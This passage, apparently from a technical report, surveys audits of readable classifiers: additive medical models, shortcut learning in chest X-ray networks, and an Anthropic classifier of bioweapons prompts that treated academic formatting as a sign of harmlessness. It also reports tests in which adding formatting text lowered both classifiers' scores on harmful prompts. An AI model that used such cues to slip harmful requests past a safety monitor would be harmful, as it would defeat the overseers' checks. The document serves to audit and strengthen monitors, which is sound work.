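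A default value at the end of a scale may leave no odd shape in the curve. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality in the ICU* (2024) describes how staff sometimes enter the lowest possible coma score, 3, for patients who are too heavily sedated to assess. Readers expect a high risk at 3, so a curve that is somewhat too low there would look normal.

### Editing the curves

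GAM Changer, the editing tool that two earlier papers introduced, runs in a web browser. The user loads a trained model and a sample of cases, then selects a stretch of a curve to change. The user can draw a straight line across the stretch, flatten it to the value at one of its ends, drag it, delete its effect or force it to run in one direction. To force a direction, the software finds the one-directional curve closest to the original, giving more weight to values that many cases share. Panels beside the plot show the change in accuracy, what else the affected cases have in common, and a history of edits with the reason for each.

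In *Interpretability, Then What?*, a physician used the tool to edit a model of which children should receive treatment for sepsis, trained on data from a hospital with 26,564 young patients. The physician removed a peak in risk at 96°F, because nothing in physiology makes 96°F more dangerous than 95°F. The physician also removed a dip between 103°F and 104°F, which may have come from doctors waiting to see whether a fever medicine worked. Someone without medical training might well have replaced a plateau in the breathing rate curve with a straight line, but the physician kept it because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe fast without having sepsis.

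Some flaws in this model would not appear as an odd shape in any curve. The label was whether a child was treated for sepsis, so a child whose sepsis doctors missed counts as a negative case.

The same paper reports sessions with seven data scientists, who edited a model that predicts whether people will repay loans. The predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debts went from 0% to 3% of income, which seems backwards. Five of the seven thought the rise made sense, since people without debts may have little experience with credit, but they disagreed about whether to change it. Two flattened it, one because "we do not want a model to punish people with no debt". Another kept it, and another wanted to ask finance experts first.

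### Language models as readers

Reading thousands of curves is tedious. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues proposed giving the job to a language model. They wrote each curve as a text list of intervals, with the contribution and error bars for each interval. They asked GPT-4 to summarise the curves one at a time and point out anything abnormal, then to describe the whole model from those summaries. This works for additive models because each curve can be understood on its own.

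In one example from the paper, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the average risk of death for an 82-year-old with pneumonia. GPT-4 applied the sigmoid function to the age curve's contribution, 0.29, and answered 57.2%. The researchers know these models well, but they did not notice the error, and the paper calls the answer correct. The answer is about four times too high because 0.29 is only one term of the model's sum. About 11% of the patients died, which puts the constant near −2.1, so an 82-year-old who is average in other respects has a risk of around 14%.

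Language models have improved a great deal since then. In the stroke experiment by Liu and Yang, GPT-6 Astra saw only the stroke models' predictions for inputs it made up, not their curves. It found nearly every planted flaw, and in 68 of the 69 successful runs it put that flaw first on its list. The other problems it listed were less reliable. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed a test that mostly required an effect of at least 0.25 on the log-odds scale. Most of these failures described real but tiny features of the model, typically steps of about 0.15. Another 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model.

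Explainable boosting machines drew the most reports, averaging 22.5 per run against 1.5 for logistic regression. Their curves are built from steps, and each step can be reported. Models without a planted flaw also drew more reports than models with one, 17.3 per run against 10.0, so a long list of problems does not indicate a serious flaw. The unexpected relationships were usually not discoveries about patients, either. Liu and Yang tested 601 of them from the unflawed models on patients who joined the trial later, and only 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features.

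### Do people notice?

These audits report what experts found, so they don't show how much a typical reader would miss. Measuring that requires planting flaws and watching people look for them, which Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) did with 11 data scientists in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They took American census data from 1994, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and added six problems that practitioners had described in interviews. Six participants had an explainable boosting machine and its plots. The other five had a black-box model with SHAP, a tool that divides each prediction among the features in proportion to their estimated influence. Everyone received a tutorial and answered questions that pointed towards each problem.

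| Problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| 10% of high earners had their age replaced by the average, 38, which put a spike in the predictions | 4 of 11 |
| Three different names for the same kind of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| A model trained on 1994 data might not work today | 10 of 11 |
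| Finding improvements from 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

The age spike is the same kind of flaw as the notch in the P/F curve. Seven of 11 professionals missed it, even though one question asked specifically about age and income. Participants caught the four flaws in the top rows in 11 of 44 chances (25%). This count excludes the question about 1994, which a participant could answer from general knowledge, and the last task, which was a search for improvements. The counts combine both tools and the group is small, so the true rate for additive-model plots could be quite different.

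Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed. Many leaned towards deploying a model despite noticing something suspicious about it, and some did so even when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense. More experienced participants did this less.

A larger set of experiments tested whether seeing inside a model helps people catch its mistakes on individual cases. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Some also saw the model's coefficients, and the model used either two features or eight.

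The crucial case was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the coefficients corrected the prediction less than people who could not, even though the $350,000 was on their screen. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result. In a third, participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, participants skipped that step and the difference returned, but it disappeared again when the researchers warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers think that the coefficients overloaded people with numbers and distracted them from the apartment.

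Readable models can still be useful for audits. The participants were laypeople pricing one apartment at a time, whereas an auditor looks for flaws in the model as a whole. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the odd apartments by reading the coefficients and working out where the model would fail, which is what an auditor of a monitor would do. The result applies more directly to someone who reviews flagged conversations one by one with a list of contributions beside each. That reviewer may trust a bad score more because its arithmetic is visible.

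Experience may help less than hoped. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists used SHAP plots to explore a model of Titanic survival, then answered ten questions. The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%, a gap that could easily be chance with so few people. It is still plausible that, as the paper suggests, novices went through the plots thoroughly while experts skimmed them for whatever fitted their hypotheses. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7.

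### Which signs carry over to internal features

Jumps at round numbers are of little use for finding flaws in how a monitor uses internal features. A feature's strength has no natural unit, and nobody has written a rule that takes effect when it reaches 5.0, so a jump there is no more suspicious than one at 4.7. The jump may also be legitimate, because weak activity can be noise while strong activity means the topic is present. A jump at a round number would still be a useful warning sign for any ordinary measurement that a team adds to the monitor, such as prompt length in tokens.

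The missing-value sign carries over to SAE features in a different form. An SAE's output has no blank entries, but most entries are zero. A zero can mean that the concept is absent or that it is present and the feature failed to respond, a failure Tian and colleagues found in a minority of well-named features. Both cases fall at the same point on the curve, like the healthy and sick patients at 323.6, so no edit at that point can separate them. Unlike the P/F notch, this mixture would probably not look odd, because every curve has many examples at zero. A reviewer would have to check texts where the concept is present but the feature is zero.

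A curve that runs in the wrong direction is the most useful of the three signs because it does not depend on units. If a feature for weapons instructions lowers the score, or raises it up to a point and then lowers it, that deserves an explanation. One would expect the fall at high values if blatant requests had counted as harmless because the language model refused them. But this warning sign depends on the feature's name being right, and features with vague names may have no expected direction.

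Reviewers may miss even a clear sign. The data scientists who missed the age spike were looking at a feature that everyone understands, and a question had directed them to it. A reviewer with thousands of internal features, whose names are guesses, will probably do worse. In the apartment experiments, directing attention to the odd case helped. For a monitor, reviewers could write down before opening any plots which features should raise the score, lower it or have no effect. A program could then list the curves that differ from these expectations by more than some minimum size, which would exclude the hundreds of trivial steps. The automatic ranking of suspicious features described in a later section could put the list in order. A team could also plant a few flaws in copies of its own monitor and count how many its reviewers find.

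## Chest-scan models that learned the hospital instead of the disease

The hospital models described so far had named inputs, such as age and creatinine, and a reader could inspect a curve for each. A chest X-ray is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel means anything by itself, so an image classifier is more like a monitor that reads raw activations. Researchers have had to find its spurious cues in other ways. The classifiers in this section are evidence about how easily shortcuts arise and which methods expose them, although they are neither additive models nor monitors of language models.

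### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept those from Indiana for testing. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling software there also counted reports as positive if they mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

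| Test images | AUC of the network trained on both systems |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network seems to do better on the two systems together than on either alone. This can happen because AUC compares random pairs of images, and many pairs in the combined set contain one image from each system. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the images without pneumonia. A rule that ignores the image and ranks everything from Mount Sinai above everything from the NIH therefore reaches an AUC of 0.861. The network did about as well in Indiana as within Mount Sinai, so its AUC fell from 0.931 on the combined set to 0.815 in Indiana mostly because the combined figure was inflated. The Indiana figure is uncertain because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

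To use this shortcut, the network has to recognise the hospital from the image, which turned out to be easy. A second network, which Zech and colleagues trained to name the hospital system, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heat maps of the regions that influenced it most pointed to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would probably not have solved the problem. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. (At that depth in the network, each region also carries some information from its neighbours.)

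None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, so Zech and colleagues tested it with training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the division of cases between the two systems varied. When both systems had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those systems and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the same systems but fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images.

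Using data from a single hospital doesn't necessarily remove these cues. At Mount Sinai, a network classified portable X-rays as coming from a ward or the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

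### Why ordinary test sets miss shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses the pneumonia network as one example of a general pattern and illustrates the pattern with a toy problem. A network learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training data, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could classify these pictures by at least three rules, using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules would work equally well on a test set with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the positions.

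A shortcut is a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Someone who knows what the classifier is for therefore has to choose test data on which the possible rules give different predictions.

The obvious choice of test data for a medical classifier is data from another hospital. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, ran this test on a type of model that many teams published early in the pandemic. They built a dataset in the usual way, combining 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from the NIH. Any difference between the two sources therefore predicts the label perfectly. Janizek called this "worst-case confounding" in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School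 (2021), and said that the usual corrections for confounding do not work when the association is perfect. The team also built a second dataset, whose positive and negative images both came from the Valencia region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other. Since an AUC of 0.5 is guessing, about half of their apparent skill had disappeared. Drawing all the images from one region had not prevented the problem. The gap was no smaller with a simpler classifier, essentially a probe, that used logistic regression on 1,024 activations from a network trained on ordinary photographs.

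A test at another hospital can still miss a shortcut that works in both places. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. Networks could also identify a patient's sex in either dataset, so if COVID-19 were more common among men in both, a classifier could gain accuracy from sex without detecting any disease. Zech and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a classifier can learn to detect the chest tube that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. It may do well at every hospital but miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. Similarly, a second dataset of harmful prompts is a weak test of a monitor if it was collected the same way as the first.

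### From suspicion to test

DeGrave and colleagues used two tools to find candidate cues in the COVID-19 networks. Saliency maps showed which pixels had the most influence on a prediction. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, arrows that authors had drawn on published figures, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The second tool, an image generator, learned to make X-rays without COVID-19 resemble the positive images, and the reverse. It changed the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it often changed the markers and image borders too.

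They then edited images to test the candidate cues. In one pair, they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image. The network's score for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01 on the log-odds scale, which is a rise in probability from about one in a million to 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four raised the score more. In another negative image, they moved the patient's shoulders up to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images, and the predicted odds rose several hundredfold. These examples show how much a cue can affect the score of a single image, but not its typical effect.

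The edits are much better evidence than the maps. A map shows where a network is sensitive, so someone still has to decide what in that area matters. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, for instance, maps of correct predictions highlighted the lower lungs along with heart-monitor wiring and annotations. The paper describes the wiring and annotations only as possible shortcuts.

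### Explanations for a cue that nobody suspects

The COVID-19 researchers were looking for shortcuts. Using explanations to find one is harder for someone who has no particular cue in mind. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting cues in three image tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images the network had placed in other classes. They counted a network as flawed if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for every cue.

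They compared three kinds of explanation, all of which someone applies after training:

- Heat maps of influential pixels, in four versions.
- Concept scores. The user supplies a list of concepts with example images, and the method measures how much a prediction depends on each.
- A ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

On images with the tag, the heat maps of flawed networks highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map, which marks only the tag, was 0.47 to 0.88 on a scale where unrelated images score close to zero. But the heat maps of sound networks, which ignored the tag, scored almost as high, at 0.41 to 0.81. So a reviewer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned little about whether the network used it. None of the heat maps reliably revealed the blur.

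When the reviewer has only images without the cue, the maps have no tag to highlight. The researchers simulated this by comparing the maps of flawed and sound networks on clean images, and concluded that the maps would not reveal the flaw. But the maps did differ for three of the four versions, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which the researchers elsewhere call weak. Still, a reviewer in practice has no sound copy of the network to compare with, and a difference alone would not point to a tag.

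Of the three methods, concept scores are the most like a readout of named features. They identified the tag and the stripes when the concept list included them, and gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When the list omitted the planted cue, the scores for the remaining concepts did not differ detectably between flawed and sound networks.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

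| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered the rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3 and left the sound model at 4. That is a small improvement, but a 3 is neutral and would not stop a deployment. Only people given both concept scores and a warning leaned towards rejecting the flawed model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure the same ability and concludes, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

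### Auditing Sybil by editing scans

Sybil is a neural network that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer over six years from a single CT scan. It has done well in many clinical validation studies. In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) tested what Sybil's predictions depend on by adding things to scans and taking things out.

They mainly target nodules, the small growths that radiologists examine for signs of cancer. To remove a nodule, they blank out the area around it and have an image generator fill the gap. Nodules take up a tiny fraction of the lung, so the generator almost always fills in healthy tissue. To insert one, they paste in a nodule from another patient, add some noise and let the generator blend it into its surroundings. Two radiologists looked at 40 small blocks of tissue, half of them edited, and could not reliably tell which were real.

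For a scan with N nodules, the researchers produce all 2^N versions, each with a different subset of the nodules, and run Sybil on every one. They then fit this formula to the scores, on the log-odds scale:

score ≈ μ + Σ φ_i · n_i + Σ φ_ij · n_i · n_j

Here n_i is 1 if nodule i is present and 0 otherwise, φ_i is the nodule's own effect, φ_ij is the pair term for nodules i and j, and μ is the score of the scan with no nodules. In an invented example, Sybil scores a scan −3 with neither of two nodules, −2 with only the first, −2.5 with only the second and −1 with both. The nodules' own effects are then +1 and +0.5, and the pair term is +0.5.

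This description has the same form as an additive model with pair terms, but it covers one scan at a time, and changing a term would not change Sybil. On most scans, the nodules' individual effects reproduced the scores almost perfectly, and adding pair terms did the same for nearly all the rest. The good fit is most informative for scans with three or more nodules, because with two nodules there are four terms and four scores, so an exact fit is guaranteed.

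Much of the behavior the audit found in Sybil was sensible. Across about 200,000 insertions, Sybil responded more strongly to nodules in the upper lobes, as established clinical risk models do, and it treated the left and right lungs alike. But its response to malignant nodules weakened near the edge of the lung, where the most common type of lung cancer usually grows. The researchers suspect this is because of how the network pads the borders of its input. In one patient with cancer, Sybil correctly predicted a high risk even though the nodules' total contribution was about zero, so nearly all of the score came from the background.

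A list of nodules cannot show which background features affected the prediction. The researchers therefore added any region that received a lot of weight from Sybil's attention mechanism, the part of the network that weights different areas of the scan, and replaced those regions in the same way. In one patient without cancer, two heart-monitoring electrodes stuck to the chest accounted for half of the predicted risk. In another scan, the most influential region contained what looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown. Replacing random regions of the lung had almost no effect, so editing the scan was not enough by itself to explain the changes in predicted risk.

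### Cues that are missing from the list

If the list had included only nodules, the electrodes' effect would have been part of μ, a single unexplained number. The decomposition would have fitted just as well, because the electrodes stay in place in every version of the scan. A good fit therefore does not show whether the list is complete.

Similarly, if a team trains a probe on raw activations and then explains it with a list of internal features, a cue outside the list can drive the score without appearing in the explanation. An additive monitor is safer in this respect, because its score depends only on the features it includes. But a cue can still affect the score through a feature named for something else. If the list has no feature for report-style formatting, the formatting may still affect a feature named "technical instructions", and a curve that rises with technical instructions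 looks reasonable.

A team that includes only features related to misbehaviour can miss spurious cues, as the auditors could when they looked only at nodules. It would be better to add features for style, length, language and source, which should have little effect, so that a large effect stands out. Even then, no single feature may capture some cues. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that overall contrast and sharpness can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays. A writing style could be just as diffuse, slightly affecting hundreds of internal features without producing a suspicious curve for any of them.

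Changing the input avoids this problem, because the score moves whether or not anyone has named the features involved. But each edit tests only a cue that someone has thought of, while a readout covers every listed feature at once. An audit therefore needs both, as later sections describe for probes on language models. The edits also need controls, because removing the headings from a prompt, for example, also shortens it. A team should compare the change in score with the effect of cutting a similar amount of ordinary text, much as DeGrave and colleagues compared the markers with random patches.

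## A bioweapons-prompt classifier that trusted academic formatting

Anthropic researchers found a more direct case than the hospital models and chest-scan networks. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described a classifier that separates harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They read its coefficients and found that it treated academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness. The work was preliminary, and they asked readers to treat it like a few minutes of a colleague's thoughts at a lab meeting. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they used, but the work is an early example of finding a spurious cue in a safety classifier by reading named internal features.

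### Two classifiers trained on the same prompts

The team generated synthetic prompts to train its classifiers. It tested the classifiers on several other datasets, including five numbered synthetic sets and one written by people.

Both classifiers use activations from a middle layer of the language model. One is an ordinary probe on the raw activations, and the other uses SAE features. The team used maximum pooling to get one number per feature for the whole prompt, taking each feature's highest activity at any token. This gives longer prompts more chances of a high value, a problem that also affects the hallucination detector in a later section.

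Each classifier is a logistic regression with a penalty on its coefficients:

- Internal features: prediction error + λ · Σ |w_j| (an L1 penalty)
- Raw activations: prediction error + λ · Σ w_j² (an L2 penalty)

The penalty strength λ was the value that performed best on held-out prompts from set 1. The L1 penalty grows at the same rate however small a coefficient is, so a feature that barely improves the fit gets a coefficient of exactly zero. The L2 penalty on a tiny coefficient is close to zero, so most coefficients stay small without reaching zero. The SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had a million features, and nobody could read that many coefficients. L1 leaves a shorter list, possibly with no loss of accuracy. Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained similar classifiers on GPT-4o and saw no difference in performance between the two penalties (*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders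 for activation monitoring*).

With maximum pooling, the feature classifier did about as well as the raw probe, or slightly better, on synthetic prompts. The raw probe did slightly better on human-written prompts in the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) later disputed the favourable comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, as the next section describes.

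### From a coefficient to a count

Bricken and colleagues looked at the prompts that activated each of the features that mattered most to the classifier. One feature had a large negative coefficient, so it pushed the score towards harmless. It activated on text that specified the formatting of an academic publication. This made them suspicious, because formatting has no obvious bearing on whether a request is dangerous. They add that the association makes some sense, since a request in the style of a journal article sounds innocent.

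They then counted how often the feature was active in each dataset, and how many of the prompts that activated it were harmful. In sets 1, 2 and 3, it was active on 10% to 15% of prompts, and a strong majority of these were harmless. The training prompts came from the same distribution as set 1, so the classifier had learned a real pattern in its data.

An invented example shows how a cue in a minority of prompts can earn a large coefficient. Take 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, with the feature active on 24 of the harmful ones and 96 of the harmless ones:

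| | Harmful | Harmless | Odds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 24 | 96 | 0.25 |
| Feature inactive | 476 | 404 | 1.18 |

A logistic regression on this feature alone, treated as on or off, would give it a coefficient of log(0.25/1.18), or about −1.55. The predicted odds of harm would be nearly five times lower when the feature is active, although it is inactive on 88% of the prompts.

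The three sets are not fully independent, because set 3 is set 2 translated into other languages and encodings. The similar counts in those two sets therefore mainly suggest that the feature still responds after translation.

*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* (2026) suggests part of the reason a classifier would use formatting when the dangerous content is right there in the prompt. Its experiments trained probes on passages in which two properties always coincided, such as Spanish code against English prose, and then used Spanish prose and English code to see which property the probe had learned. A single strength rating for each of 37 properties predicted the learned property in 96.5% of pairs. For probes, a property's strength depended mostly on how far it shifts the average activations. Language was among the strongest properties, and harmfulness and lying were among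 the weakest. The main experiments used a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and the write-up gives about an 80% chance that its overall story is correct. The Anthropic data also differed from the experiments in that formatting and harmlessness coincided only some of the time. Still, if harmfulness shifts the activations only slightly, a probe is more likely to rely on other properties that help it classify prompts.

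### Removing the feature

Bricken and colleagues next set the feature to zero in every prompt and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on sets 1, 2 and 3 but not on sets 4 and 5, and the effect on the human-written set was neutral.

Removing the feature lowered performance on the same three sets in which it was active mostly on harmless prompts. In data with that bias, formatting does predict the label, so a classifier that ignores it has less to go on. Suppose that in the invented example the other features leave the classifier undecided about the 120 formatted prompts. Calling them all harmless gets 80% right, and guessing gets 50%. The difference measures how well formatting predicts the label in that dataset, not whether people who ask for academic formatting in real use are harmless, so the drop alone is not a reason to keep the feature.

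*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) illustrates how much test data from the same sources as the training data can overstate a monitor's performance. Fomin trained probes to detect malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets. On new prompts from the same datasets, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Spurious cues may not explain the whole drop, because a held-out dataset can also contain kinds of attack that were absent from the training data.

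The neutral result on the human-written set weakly favours removing the feature. If the people who wrote those prompts rarely mentioned academic formatting, deleting the feature would have changed little whether or not the cue was sound. A controlled test by Bricken and colleagues is more informative. When they added text that activates the feature to harmful prompts, the scores of both classifiers fell, so the weakness found through the readout also affected the opaque probe. Both classifiers were trained on the same prompts, and raw activations also carry information about formatting.

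They do not report repeating this test on the retrained classifier, so it is unclear whether deleting one feature fixed the flaw. The case is still good evidence that the flaw was real and that reading the coefficients exposed it.

### Counting features in other datasets

Later work has turned the count into a general method. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compare two datasets by calculating the share of documents in each that activate a given feature, then listing the features whose shares differ most. They tested the method on film descriptions with known genres and chatbot answers with known tones. A language model compared the top five features with the true difference, scoring 1 for a match, 0.5 for something related and 0 for something unrelated. The average scores were 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. A team building a monitor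 could compare its harmful and harmless prompts in this way before training anything.

Jiang and colleagues also search for pairs of features that occur together unexpectedly. In 10,000 training examples for the open model Tulu 3, features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for hope in the answers. The answers to many mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct" because the model that generated them had been instructed to use it. Tulu 3 learned this habit and also used the phrase in answers to some programming questions. When the researchers gave a language model the same data and asked for correlations, it did not find this one.

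The formatting cue could have a similar origin. If the instructions for generating harmless prompts mentioned students or researchers, the prompts would probably have used academic formatting. This is a guess, since Bricken and colleagues do not say. When such a cue turns up in synthetic data, the instructions that produced the data are worth reading.

A count shows that a cue is in the data, but not that a classifier relies on it. *UNMASK* (2026) tests for presence and reliance separately. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a short piece of code that checks any text for the pattern, so the counts are exact. *UNMASK* then uses edited texts to test whether the trained classifier responds to the pattern. Bricken and colleagues worked in the opposite order, starting from a coefficient that already showed reliance and using the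 count to find out where that reliance came from.

Counts can also make a spurious cue look respectable. Fomin measured how much each feature's coefficient depends on any one dataset. If w_j is the coefficient with all the data and w_j^(−i) is the coefficient after retraining without dataset i, the feature's retention is

r_j = the smallest value of w_j^(−i) / w_j over all datasets i.

A retention near 1 means that no single dataset matters much. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 were shortcuts for Llama 3.1 8B and 22 for Gemma 3 27B. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so a simple count over the pooled data would have made them look like good evidence. With a cut-off of 2 instead of 1.5, only one of the 14 would have passed. Counting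 within each dataset, as the Anthropic team did, is safer.

Low retention doesn't prove that a cue is spurious either. Six of the features that Fomin classified as shortcuts traced back to a single dataset, in which people try to extract a secret password from a chatbot. A feature for password requests would lose much of its weight without that dataset, yet it is a good sign of this kind of attack. All the examples also share the same opening instructions to the chatbot. A feature that recognised those instructions would have the same low retention but would be spurious, so someone has to read the text to tell the two apart.

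### Translated prompts and a short decision tree

The prompts in set 3 are in languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or in base64, a code that represents data as ordinary characters. On this set, the feature classifier had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw probe 0.90. The gap was smaller on set 2, which has the same prompts before translation. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, putting a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia into texting shorthand changed the raw probe's classification but not the feature classifier's.

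This advantage plausibly arises because features can respond to the same concept in several languages, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found for many of Claude 3 Sonnet's features. But set 3 also contains the formatting cue, and removing the feature lowered performance there. Some of the 0.96 may therefore come from the flaw itself, with the feature recognising academic formatting in Korean.

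Other results on language suggest the opposite. Tillman and Mossing trained classifiers on English passages about harassment and violence and tested them on other languages. The classifiers that used maximum pooling over features transferred worse than plain probes on the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a feature that activates on the English phrase "living room" but not on its French translation. A reviewer should check the languages that matter for a given monitor, feature by feature if necessary.

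The team also tried decision trees, which classify a prompt through a series of yes-or-no questions. A five-level tree did worse than logistic regression, though trees on internal features beat trees on raw activations. As an illustration, they drew a two-level tree with three features, all about dangerous pathogens or how someone might handle them. The thresholds are close to zero, so each question is effectively whether a feature is active at all. A reviewer can read the whole tree at a glance and see that no question concerns style. That is partly because the tree is so small. A full five-level tree has 31 questions, which leaves more room for one about style.

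### Gaps in the readout

Each feature in the logistic regression has a straight-line effect on the sum. In an invented example, a harmful prompt has a sum of +4 (a score of 98%) and the formatting feature has a coefficient of −2. The feature lowers the sum to +3 (95%) at an activity of 0.5 and to −2 (12%) at an activity of 3. A shape function could level off after the first small drop if the data supported that, but the Anthropic classifier's readout cannot show whether the true relationship has a threshold or a bend.

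Some of the information was also outside the features. The team trained a separate classifier on the remainder, which is the difference between the real activations and the SAE's reconstruction, and it performed about as well as classifiers using the features or the raw activations. The team suspects that the SAE's penalty shrinks every feature slightly, leaving traces of each in the remainder. Where the features had trailed the raw probe, adding this classifier's output to them closed the gap. That improvement isn't worthwhile for someone inspecting the model, because the new term has no readable name and could carry any cue, including academic formatting.

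These results come from one task, and Anthropic did not release the data, so outside researchers cannot repeat the count or look for other cues. In later work on safety classifiers that use less compute, Anthropic again used synthetic training data and tested linear probes on raw activations. Such a probe can learn the same kind of cue, but its coefficients have no names that could alert a reader to it.

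The report also doesn't show how many cues a reader would miss. Bricken and colleagues mention several spurious correlations in the synthetic data but describe only this one, which they found among the most important features. They could easily have missed a rare or diffuse cue, and they report no test with planted cues.

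## A test on 113 datasets of whether readable features find more than a plain probe

The formatting cue turned up in a single classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 classification datasets to test whether classifiers built on SAE features are more accurate than ordinary probes, and whether reading the features exposes flaws that an ordinary probe would leave hidden. The features did not consistently improve accuracy. Reading them exposed flaws in several datasets, but the team later found two of those flaws with an ordinary probe.

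### How the comparison worked

The tasks included recognising spam, telling basketball players from other athletes by name, and deciding whether a headline had run on the front page. A few, such as detecting toxic prompts or hate speech, resemble a monitor's work. For most experiments, the team took activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text.

As baselines, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic regression, boosted trees and small neural networks. For the SAE probes, they first had to choose from as many as a million features. For each feature j they calculated

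d_j = |average activity on positive examples − average activity on negative examples|

and kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest d_j. They then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. This is a linear additive model, so the results apply to coefficients and not to curves. The selection step also offers no protection against spurious cues. A cue that separates the training labels well gets a large d_j whether or not it has anything to do with the task.

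With several SAE probes per task, some will beat the baselines on test data by luck. The team therefore imitated someone who has to pick a classifier before seeing the test data:

gain = test AUC of the chosen method with SAE probes available − test AUC of the chosen method without them

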